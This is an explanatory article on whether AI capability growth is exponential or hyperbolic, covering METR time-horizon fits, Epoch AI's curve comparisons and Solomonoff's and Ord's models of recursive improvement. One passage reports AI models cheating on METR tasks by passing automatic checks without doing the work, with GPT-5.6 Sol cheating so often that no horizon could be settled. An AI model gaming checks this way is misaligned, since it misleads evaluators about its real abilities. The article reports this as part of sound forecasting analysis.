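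When both curves are fitted to minutes, the exponential fits better by a factor of fifty. The hyperbola seems to fit much better when the exponential is fitted to logarithms instead, because the errors are still measured in minutes. That exponential is never wrong by more than about a quarter, but its 22-minute error on the last model dominates the sum. The hyperbola is wrong by a factor of four on the first model, which adds only about 10 to the sum.

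The hyperbola's advantage on METR's data also disappeared when both curves were fitted in the same way. When gjm ran the original code, the total error was 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2 and 1.29 for the exponential. Fitted in the same way as the hyperbola, the exponential had an error of 0.107. (gjm's first comment gave the hyperbola's error as 0.141, which is still higher than the exponential's.) On a logarithmic scale, the hyperbola did much worse than the exponential. That scale is probably more suitable, since METR's uncertainty about a horizon is about a factor of two at any length, not a fixed number of minutes.

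Valentin2026 confirmed the mistake and added a notice to the top of the post, calling the error big and saying that the motivation for trying such curves still stood but had no experimental confirmation so far. In a second notice, Valentin2026 acknowledged that the analysis should also have accounted for METR's confidence intervals.

gjm did not claim to have shown that growth is exponential. A double exponential was almost indistinguishable from the exponential by eye, with a similar error, but predicted much faster growth later. An S-curve had a lower error, as one would expect from its extra parameters, and predicted much slower growth. gjm thought the exponential was a decent choice for short-term forecasts and advised extreme caution about anything longer.

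### How the curves did afterwards

METR has since measured enough models to check these fits. gjm published the parameters of the exponential, which doubles every 137 days and passes one hour in late February 2025. The hyperbolas can be reconstructed from their singularities and the dates when they reach a working month of 167 hours. The table gives each curve's value on the release dates of three later models.

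| Model | Measured | Exponential | Hyperbola, q = 2 | Hyperbola, q = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 3.9 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.6 | 21 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 7.7 | 200 | 21 |

The curve with q = 1 reached its singularity before any of these models came out. By April 2026, the curve with q = 2 was far above the top of METR's interval for Mythos Preview. The hyperbola with q = 3, however, did better than the exponential on all three models. gjm was right about the error in the comparison, but the winning curve turned out too low.

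This supports the hyperbola less than it seems to, because both fits used the old suite, on which GPT-5 had a horizon of 2.3 hours instead of 3.6. Scaling both curves up by that ratio gives Mythos Preview a horizon of 12 hours on the exponential and 32 hours on the q = 3 hyperbola. Both values are within the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and the exponential's is somewhat closer to the central estimate. An exponential with a slightly shorter doubling time would also have fitted all three models well.

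The q = 3 hyperbola became infinite on 15 November 2026, five days before METR published its update. Nobody has reported a model that completes half of all software tasks regardless of length. The hyperbolas with larger q have later singularities, so they have not failed yet, but they also resemble an exponential most closely.

### Several shapes for the same data

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, also published on LessWrong, makes a more careful comparison. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions. Each task has a difficulty, which tends to rise with the time people need to complete it but can differ between tasks of the same length. Each AI model has an ability, and its probability of success depends on how far that ability exceeds the task's difficulty. The analysis jointly estimates the difficulties, the abilities, and a curve for how ability grows over time.

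Ability here behaves like the logarithm of the horizon, so a straight line in ability corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. The three alternatives were a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off. The quadratic gives superexponential growth, as does the power law with the exponent that best fit the data, but neither has a finite-time singularity.

All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach one month or 125 years differ widely. Some forecasters associate the 125-year level with a fully automated programmer.

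| Shape of ability over time | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The analysis is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The author also tried a model with a finite-time singularity. The posterior for the date of the singularity was practically the same as the prior, so someone who expected a singularity in 2030 before seeing the data would still expect it in 2030 afterwards. This is the most damaging result in the analysis for a hyperbolic forecast, because the date is the forecast's main output and here it is the analyst's own assumption.

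The posterior ruled out growth slower than exponential, which the power law can also represent. A METR researcher replied in the comments that including the earlier models, back to GPT-2 in 2019, would probably narrow the choice further, to the straight line and a slightly superexponential power law. The author then refitted all four curves to the merged data. They still scored about equally well, but none fit the visible kink in 2024. A line with one bend might have done better, but the author did not fit one.

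The score used to compare the shapes was a lenient test. It measures how well a model predicts individual results left out of the fit, but the model can still roughly estimate an AI system's ability from that system's other results. Leaving out all the later systems and predicting them from the earlier ones would test the shape more directly. The research organisation Epoch AI used this kind of test for several indicators of AI progress.

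The author also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, because the hardest tasks of a given length lower the average success rate more than the easiest ones raise it. In the comments, a statistician who does some work with METR agreed with averaging over all tasks of a given length, but had built a different Bayesian model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's published ones. Even a tenfold error would matter less than the choice of curve. It would delay the one-month mark at 80% by 20 months on the straight line and by 11 months on the quadratic, while switching curves moves the 125-year mark by two and a half years.

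### A logistic curve

The data might be consistent with growth that is already slowing, as well as with a singularity. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) make this case in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to 15 frontier models on METR's old suite, the latest from 19 November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which the horizon gains fewer minutes each month, fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

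The mean squared error was 27 for the logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison has the same problem as Valentin2026's, because Ge and his co-authors fitted the logistic curve to the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted the exponential to their logarithms. Unlike Valentin2026, they acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also note that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. Their stated aim was to show that existing forecasts are fragile, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible.

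The logistic curve predicts a ceiling of about three and a half hours on the old suite, because such a curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons a little under two hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, added in December 2025, was already 4.8 hours, though its interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Models from 2026 show that the ceiling was too low. Even if the ceiling is raised to about five and a half hours to allow for the new suite, the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval is higher, at 8.5 hours.

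Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, which has fared better. It treats a model's capability as the product of two parts, what the model can do without reasoning and what it gains from training to reason step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 did from late 2024. Each part follows its own logistic curve, and the fit put the inflection points in November 2024 for the base part and June 2026 for the reasoning part. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so the measurements up to Mythos Preview cannot be evidence against it. The November update is evidence against an early plateau, but five months is a short time for a slowdown to show.

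The reasoning behind this second model is more persuasive than the fit. If AI progress consists of separate technologies that each level off, a steady exponential requires a new breakthrough whenever an old one levels off, and the past trend doesn't guarantee the next one. The argument applies even more strongly to a hyperbola, which would require breakthroughs to come faster and faster or get larger and larger. A later version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, has the more confident subtitle "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", though the goal stated in its abstract is still to show that forecasts are fragile.

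### Where the tasks run out

The curves separate at long horizons, where METR has few tasks. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. METR timed people on 5 of the 31 tasks that last at least eight hours. It relies on estimates for the other 26, and in METR's analysis one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of four.

With so few long tasks, a strong model's horizon depends heavily on the shape of its fitted success curve. METR gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes fails tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Changing all of those failures to successes lowers its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9, even though its results have improved. The logistic curve predicts near-perfect results on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve slope more gently and cross 50% at a longer task length.

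Other reasonable choices change the same model's estimated horizon by similar amounts. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of public machine-learning problems. Correcting for errors in the task lengths would reduce the horizon by perhaps 25 to 40%, though METR is very unsure of this figure. Most of these changes lower the newest horizons but barely affect the older ones, so they would lengthen the latest doubling times and make the series look less like a hyperbola. They are also large enough to remove much of the difference between the exponential and the q = 3 hyperbola, which were less than a factor of two apart in February 2026.

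Cheating has made the problem worse, because a model gets credit if it finds a way to pass the automatic check without doing the task. Among runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours, METR judged at least 16% illegitimate, according to Metavert. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that in June 2026 METR could not settle on a horizon for it. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours with those runs excluded, and more than 270 hours with them counted as successes.

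For late June 2026, gjm's exponential gave a time horizon of 11.5 hours and Valentin2026's q = 3 hyperbola gave 79 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol falls almost exactly on the exponential if cheating counts as failure, and close to the hyperbola if the cheating runs are excluded. These near-matches are partly luck, because both curves were fitted to results from the old suite, but the choice of scoring rule makes about as much difference as the choice of curve. METR does not regard any of its three figures for the model as a robust measurement.

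## Curves fitted to several AI indicators: Pedersen and Epoch AI

METR's series is short and uncertain, so some forecasters have looked for the same curvature in several measures of AI progress at once. Two attempts from 2026 used the same hyperbolic formula. Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fitted it to five indicators and got a singularity in 2034. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* included it among eight candidate curves for four measures of capability, and straight lines predicted later models best.

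### Pedersen's five indicators

Pedersen's first indicator was the scores of leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. The others were the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) that a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour posted to the preprint server arXiv over the previous twelve months. He rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1, inverted the release intervals so that a shorter gap counted as a higher value, and took the logarithm of tokens per dollar, which span five orders of magnitude. He then fitted

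y = k/(t* − t) + c

This is the standard hyperbola with q = 1, shifted by a constant c. Each indicator has its own k and c, but all five share the singularity date t*.

Pedersen gives two reasons for choosing a hyperbola. Better AI helps people build better AI, and an exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, so it could not give him the date he wanted. The second reason assumes the result that the fit is supposed to test. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* used a safer method. It took six series that earlier researchers had treated as roughly exponential and fitted curves that could grow faster or slower than an exponential, so the fits could have shown no acceleration. Doubling times shrank in all six series.

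Once t* is fixed, 1/(t* − t) is a known number for every data point, and ordinary linear regression gives k and c. Pedersen tried many values of t* and looked for the one with the smallest total error across the five indicators. The best value was always the latest date the search allowed, so it reflected the limit of the search range and not a singularity in the data. This happened because a hyperbola with a distant singularity is nearly straight over a few years, and straight lines fitted most of the indicators well.

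He then examined each indicator separately, using R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. He reasoned that if a series curves towards a singularity, R² should peak at a finite t* and then decline. Only the count of papers had such a peak. For the other four, the fit kept improving as t* moved further away and the hyperbola flattened into a line.

The date therefore comes from the papers alone. Pedersen gives it to the millisecond, on a Tuesday in 2034, and includes a countdown. Without the papers, the fitted date moves to the edge of the search range, while dropping any other indicator leaves it unchanged. Copilot's series has only two points, so a hyperbola with any t* passes exactly through both. After a reader pointed out that three of the MMLU scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond.

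### What a peak in R² can show

A peak in R² is much weaker evidence than Pedersen suggests, because an ordinary exponential produces one too. For a quantity that doubles every year, with the values 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a straight line has an R² of 0.82. Pedersen's hyperbola reaches 0.998 with t* about a year and a half after the last value, and fits less well if t* is earlier or later. Someone using his procedure would infer a singularity from a series that has none. The R² peak for the paper count shows that the count curves upward, which steady exponential growth would also explain.

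The contrast between the papers and the other indicators also depends on how Pedersen scaled them. He took the logarithm of tokens per dollar but not of the paper count. A logarithm turns exponential growth into a straight line, so the token series might also have curved upward on its original scale. MMLU scores and Copilot's share of code cannot exceed 100%, so they could not approach infinity however fast AI improved. Pedersen mentions that MMLU scores are close to the maximum and says a proper study would need more indicators.

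He concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. He takes t* as the point beyond which the present trajectory can't continue, because either the excitement levels off or something changes in kind. He does not expect infinitely many papers in 2034. He also argues that a "social singularity" is already under way, in which people lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about AI before the machines become superintelligent. His evidence includes 1.1 million layoffs announced in 2025, more than 55,000 of which employers explicitly attributed to AI, as well as delays to European AI rules and the concentration of stock-market value in AI companies. These examples do not follow from the fit, since a count of papers does not measure how well institutions cope.

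The date is largely a joke. Pedersen calls the exercise "unhinged" and remarks that the simplicity of the procedure should worry the reader, but his argument about society seems sincere. His most useful result, which he reports in passing, is that the joint fit had no preferred date. An analyst who took the best date from that search without checking whether it was at the edge of the search range could have published it as a serious forecast.

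### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), avoids some of the problems with Pedersen's indicators. A single benchmark stops being informative once models approach the maximum score. The index combines many overlapping benchmarks, so it can compare models released years apart even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The current version uses 59 benchmarks and has scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI.

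The method resembles the exam-question analysis of METR's tasks, with whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. The scale assigns 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Expected scores rise with ability along a logistic curve, so each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If the index rises in a straight line over time, the odds therefore grow exponentially.

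Epoch AI notes that an index value is an abstract number. The size of a point depends on the statistical model, so a rise from 130 to 140 may not be as large as a rise from 150 to 160 by any other measure. A bend in the index could therefore come partly from the scale.

### How Epoch AI compared the curves

Epoch AI used the index and three other metrics: the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools. It fitted eight curves to each metric. Three use straight lines: a single line, a line with at most one bend, and separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Four accelerate but have no finite-time singularity: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law and an exponential. The eighth is Pedersen's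 hyperbola.

Pedersen scored his curves on the data used to fit them, which favors flexible curves because they can follow the noise. Epoch AI instead used expanding-window cross-validation, which imitates forecasting as new data arrive. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024, predicted the later ones and recorded the errors. It then added the next model to the training set, refitted the curves and repeated the process. A curve that has followed noise in its training set will tend to predict later models poorly.

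Epoch AI measured the error in predictions up to a year ahead and used the error at six months as its main test. It also checked whether removing a single observation, or a tenth of the daily data, would change which curve predicted best. If another curve predicted best in at least 5% of these checks, Epoch AI counted it among the best. Epoch AI acknowledges that this is an approximate way to express uncertainty, not a formal statistical test.

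| Metric | End of first training set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | June 2024 | Acceleration |
| METR's 50% time horizon (logarithm) | January 2024 | Acceleration |
| Mathematics index | September 2024 | Acceleration |
| WeirdML V2 index | January 2025 | No acceleration; a single line fitted best |

The pair of lines was the best predictor across the three metrics that accelerated. Reasoning models such as o1 started with a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on individual metrics, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

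Epoch AI fitted its hyperbola to the logarithm of the time horizon, so the fact that it did not come out best is little evidence for or against ordinary hyperbolic growth in the horizon itself. If the horizon grew as C/(t* − t)^q, its logarithm would be a constant minus q·ln(t* − t). That curve rises far more gently towards its singularity than b/(t* − t) does, and it was not among the eight.

The winning pair of lines also had the benefit of hindsight, since a forecaster in June 2024 could not have known that a new group of models was about to appear and would need its own line. The result is good evidence about how to describe the years since 2023 but weaker evidence about how to predict the next change of pace.

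### Did reasoning models cause the acceleration?

Epoch AI uses "reasoning" as shorthand for several changes that arrived within a few months of each other. Developers trained their models with more reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and the models used more computation on each answer. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, the areas that the three accelerating metrics mostly cover. Developers had not concentrated on settings like WeirdML's, which may explain why progress there did not speed up. The WeirdML data may instead be too sparse to show a speedup, since they include only about a year of models from before the change.

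The timing is harder to explain. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier analysis of the ECI, the best-fitting bent line bends on 8 April 2024, when the pace rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90% interval for that date ends in August 2024, the month before OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models. According to a comment in *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, the faster trend in the time horizon also began too early, around February or March 2024, and included several models without built-in reasoning.

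The shape of the fitted line explains part of this gap. The bent line in the earlier analysis has to be continuous, so it can't represent a jump. Newer figures from Epoch AI, based on data from September 2026, give separate trends of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. On the day the first reasoning models came out, the reasoning trend was 4.7 points above the other. The two trends cross in early February 2024 if they are extended backwards. A continuous line would therefore show a jump in September 2024 as a bend in February.

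But the non-reasoning models sped up too. In the same data, the best score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points in the year up to GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI counts as a non-reasoning model. The line of 6 points a year averages the slow and fast periods. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, which could explain some of the difference but probably not most of it. Reasoning models seem to have added to an acceleration that had already begun.

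Popst, in a comment on the Alignment Forum, suggests that the acceleration may be temporary, because AI companies were expanding expensive methods they had barely used before and could at first increase spending on them very quickly. Popst also argues that the index sped up at least 18 months before coding assistants became good enough to help researchers much. If that is right, the acceleration of 2024 cannot have come from AI speeding up AI research, so it is not evidence for the feedback loop that hyperbolic growth requires.

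### A single step or continuing acceleration

With only a few years of data, a trend that speeds up once and then holds its new pace looks much like one that keeps accelerating. The table compares three curves that start at the same value in September 2024 and each gain 28 points over the next two years. The first rises by 14 points a year throughout, like the ECI. The second starts at 11 points a year, and its pace increases by 3 points a year every year. The third is a hyperbola of Epoch AI's form, with a singularity in early 2035.

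| Years since September 2024 | Straight line | Steadily rising pace | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 70 | 92.5 | 109 |
| 10 | 140 | 260 | 3,500 |

The largest gap in the first two years is about 1.5 points, less than the uncertainty in most models' scores, which is often two or three points in each direction. The second and third curves never differ by more than about a tenth of a point in that period. After ten years the hyperbola is 25 times as high as the straight line. On the first curve, the faster pace continues until something else changes it, as in Hanson's growth modes.

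Data up to the summer of 2026 favour the step over the curve with a steadily rising pace. In Epoch AI's published scores, the best score rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. That curve would have given rates of about 12 and 15. The evidence is modest, because an error of two points in the score of o1-mini or Claude Fable 5 would change the corresponding rate by more than 2 points a year. Still, any acceleration after the step must have been small.

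The frontier was still close to the trend line in October 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, when the trend was about 167. On 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174. The trend for that week was about 168, and 174 is at the very top of its 90% prediction interval. Measured from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2, the pace is 19 points a year instead of 15.

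A smooth acceleration does not explain the new score well, because all three curves in the table put the index at about 168 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 could be an unusually good model on an unchanged trend, or the start of another step. A change in method may also have contributed. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a new way of calculating the index, and scores from the new method may not be strictly comparable with a trend fitted under the old one.

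METR's estimate for Anthropic is further evidence of a second speed-up. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but the unreleased models rule this out. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimated speed-up from a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9. If companies now hold their best models back for longer, public scores will understate recent progress. But the comparison is fair only if the earlier period includes unreleased models to the same extent. Anthropic also calculates its own version of the index, mostly from internal benchmarks, and according to the reference page *Epoch AI*, the resulting scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

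*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports slower progress in actual work, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario had implied. This is compatible with faster progress on the ECI if models are improving more quickly at tasks a computer can mark than at messier work. Epoch AI gave the same caveat about its own finding of acceleration.

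## Solomonoff's shrinking doubling times and Ord's objection

Fitting curves to data has not settled whether AI progress is hyperbolic. Some forecasters instead start from a mechanism and derive the curve from it. In the simplest case, computers design faster computers. Suppose engineers double computing speed every two years, and AI systems then take over their work. The first doubling takes two years, after which the AI researchers run twice as fast, so the second takes one year. The third takes six months and the fourth takes three months. The doubling times add up to four years, at which point computing speed becomes infinite, a singularity.

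This is hyperbolic growth with a shrinkage fraction of 0.5. The singularity comes after four years if the AI researchers get faster machines only when a doubling is complete. If they could use every small improvement immediately, speed A would follow dA/dt = kA² with k = 0.35 per year, and the singularity would come after 2.9 years.

### Solomonoff's equations

Ord traces the argument to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who gave a more detailed version in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). At the time, the cost of computing was halving about every four years. Solomonoff expected this to continue until there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. Doubling the workforce would cut the halving time to two years, and the growing artificial workforce would keep shortening it.

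His model has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is annual spending on AI researchers, scaled so that at R = 1 a year's budget at the starting prices buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The constant A is (ln 2)/4, which makes x double every four years if c stays at 1. The first equation turns money into researchers and the second turns their work into cheaper computing. Together they give

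dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the growth exponent is 2, as in Kremer's model of population. Any positive R leads to a singularity. Solomonoff put it 4.62 years away for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold lengthens the wait less than fivefold because most of the growth comes from falling prices.

Solomonoff thought the middle case was reasonable. He guessed that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million by 2025, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, and he expected the community to grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years.

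Solomonoff thought the assumption most likely to fail was the steady fall in the cost of computing, which had depended on radically new technologies such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. Ord adds that progress in chips has needed more and more researchers and capital, so doubling the number of researchers may not double the pace of progress. But Solomonoff noted in an afterthought that the parts of a large machine can share information far better than human colleagues can, so a machine n times as large might do much more than n times as much research.

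### Moravec's threshold and Kurzweil's logarithm

The roboticist Hans Moravec found that a singularity requires much less than a doubling of speed with each generation of machines. Suppose the first generation takes two years to design its successor, and faster machines need proportionally less time. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, the design times are 24 months, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, and they add up to 3.3 years. If it is only n times as fast, they are 24, 12, 8, 6 months and so on, and their total grows without limit. According to Ord, Moravec eventually located the boundary between these two outcomes just above n, at n·log(n)·log(log(n))·…, with the logarithms continuing in the same pattern.

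Moravec found this boundary by accident in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He first assumed that computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their power, and that each addition to knowledge multiplies that power. This gave a singularity, but he considered the second assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. He then weakened the link between knowledge and power step by step. When computing power was proportional to knowledge, growth was exponential, but when it rose as the square of knowledge, the singularity returned, which he had not expected.

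He looked at the gap between the two in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). Unlike a growth exponent even slightly above 1, dA/dt = A(1 + ln A) does not give a singularity, although it too grows faster than proportionally to A. Its solution starting from A = 1 is the double exponential

A = e^(e^t − 1)

Squaring the factor in brackets brings the singularity back.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, preferred the equation that has no mathematical singularity. He gave his reasons in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that the value of a network of n people to each member rises with the logarithm of n, so its total value is proportional to n·log n. If knowledge benefits from a similar network effect, its growth gains a term of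 the form A·ln A.

The table shows how long four growth equations take to reach various multiples of the starting level. All start at A = 1 with a growth rate of 100% a year, continuously compounded.

| Growth since start | dA/dt = A | A(1 + ln A) | A(1 + ln A)² | A² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 2.3 years | 1.2 years | 0.70 years | 0.90 years |
| Thousandfold | 6.9 | 2.1 | 0.87 | 0.999 |
| Millionfold | 13.8 | 2.7 | 0.93 | 0.999999 |
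| 10^100 | 230 | 5.4 | 0.996 | just under 1 |

The last two curves become infinite after exactly one year. The curve with the squared logarithm reaches every level in the table before the hyperbola does, and its growth is less concentrated in the final moments.

Kurzweil also argued that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. But his own equation passes 10^100, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, in under six years, so this is a weak reason to prefer it. His other evidence was that computing power had doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005, but three rough doubling times cannot distinguish a double exponential from a hyperbola.

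### A test for a singularity

Ord's analysis, published in August 2026, begins with a general test. Suppose the rate of change of A is some function of its level, dA/dt = f(A). At level A, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times for the whole climb gives the date of the singularity, counted from the start:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A0 to infinity

If f(A) is positive for all A ≥ A0 and the integral is finite, the model has a singularity. For f(A) = kA², the integral is 1/(kA0), which is finite. For f(A) = kA, it grows as ln A, and for f(A) = A·ln A, it grows as ln(ln A). Both increase without limit, the second extremely slowly.

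With f(A) = kA^p, the form used in most economic models of AI research, growth is either hyperbolic or no faster than exponential. The test shows that there is also a narrow range in between, where growth is faster than exponential but not hyperbolic. Kurzweil's equation falls in this range, and Ord thinks real growth could too. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to A·log A. But the range is so narrow that growth could easily drop out of it if ideas became harder to find. On its own, this part of Ord's argument would make little difference to forecasts.

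The integral in this test depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, so nobody can establish or rule out a singularity from data over a limited range. If research speed now rises more than proportionally with AI capability, that is evidence for a singularity, but the relation may weaken at higher levels. Near the boundary between a singularity and no singularity, small differences in f(A) decide the outcome, and measurements of AI capability are far too noisy to detect them.

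The choice of scale matters less for whether a trend reaches a singularity than for whether its growth is linear or exponential. Elo chess ratings are logarithms of an underlying measure of strength, so a program's rating can rise linearly while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. A singularity appears on both scales, because a quantity and its logarithm become infinite on the same date.

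### Why a fixed generation time prevents a singularity

A differential equation assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, an AI system helps build a successor, which can contribute only once it is working. Ord calls the time one round of this loop takes the generation time. Similarly, when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, and the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are short enough for an engineer to ignore, but rounds of AI development can take months or years.

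To represent the loop in steps, Ord replaces the differential equation with

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

where n counts completed rounds. Take f(A) = A², start from 1 and let each round last a year. The successive values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, followed by about 10 trillion after six years. The differential equation dA/dt = A² would have reached infinity after the first year, when the stepwise version had only doubled.

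No choice of f(A) can change this. With a fixed generation time, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same holds if generation times shrink but stay above some positive minimum. A singularity needs infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the rounds must become arbitrarily short.

The generation times must also shorten fast enough to have a finite sum, as Moravec's design times do when speed grows as n² but not when it grows only as n. By Ord's theorem, A has a singularity if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements add up without bound. If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds are complete at any date, so A is finite. If the improvements have a finite sum, A stays below a fixed level forever. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A grows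 past every level by then.

Ord gives two examples to show that exceeding one requirement cannot make up for failing the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity, because the slightly larger exponent makes its generation times add up to a finite total of about 101 years.

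Whether a loop has a singularity can have little to do with how fast it grows. If both example loops start at A = 1, then after four rounds, which take just over two years in either case, A is about 3 in the loop with a singularity and a 620-digit number in the loop without one. In the first loop, A is still only about 460 a year before the singularity, and almost all the growth comes in a final instant that no real process could reproduce.

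### What shrinking doubling times leave open

Doubling times can shrink towards zero even if the generation time never changes, because each generation can contain more doublings than the last. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, with one step a year, the average doubling time is 12 months in the first year, 7.6 in the second, 4.3 in the third and 2.2 in the fourth. A forecaster who extended the first three doubling times in a straight line to zero, as a hyperbola requires, would expect a singularity during the fourth year. In fact the sequence would reach 1,806 at the end of that year and keep growing without ever becoming infinite.

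Ord also considers a capability measure, A, that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the growth rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, A has no singularity, though an economist used to growth equations of the form kA^p might conclude from the first three months that it is hyperbolic. Treating the rates as continuously compounded, Ord gives A's growth as e^(0.05t²), with t in months.

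On a hyperbola, the inverse of the growth rate falls in a straight line to zero. If the growth rate were 10% one month and 20% the next, its inverse would fall from 10 to 5, then reach zero in the third month, when growth would be infinite. A rate of 30% in the third month would therefore be too low to fit a hyperbola. In real data the difference would be harder to see, because a measurement error could easily make a slower rise look hyperbolic.

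The same caution applies to METR's time horizons. Even if doubling times shrank steadily over a long series, the loop behind them could still have a minimum generation time, which could be found only by measuring the loop itself.

### Minimum times, ceilings and phases

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can shrink indefinitely. An AI agent can already redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. But improving pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months, and developing a successor to the most advanced chip-making machines takes decades. The fastest of these improvement loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains should run out unless the slower ones keep up.

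What happens at the minimum depends on the size of each improvement. If each round adds a fixed amount to A, growth becomes linear. If each multiplies A by a fixed factor, growth becomes exponential, which Ord finds quite plausible. On that assumption, he expects an intelligence explosion to have four phases:

- Human researchers drive progress, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- AI takes over more of the work and generation times shorten, so growth is superexponential.
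- Generation times approach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much faster machine pace.
- A approaches a ceiling, growth slows and the curve levels off.

A hyperbola might fit much of the second phase, but the transition would depart from it towards the end, because growth rates must stop rising so quickly before the third phase begins. The first three phases resemble Hanson's growth modes, in which one exponential gives way to a faster one. Here the higher growth rate comes from automation and shorter rounds, and the transition has a clear end.

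The expectation of exponential growth at machine speed is less certain than the theorem, because it assumes that each round multiplies A by the same factor. If the factor rises as systems improve, growth can stay superexponential even after generation times stop falling, as in the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42. If the factor shrinks, growth may become slower than exponential well before A reaches a ceiling.

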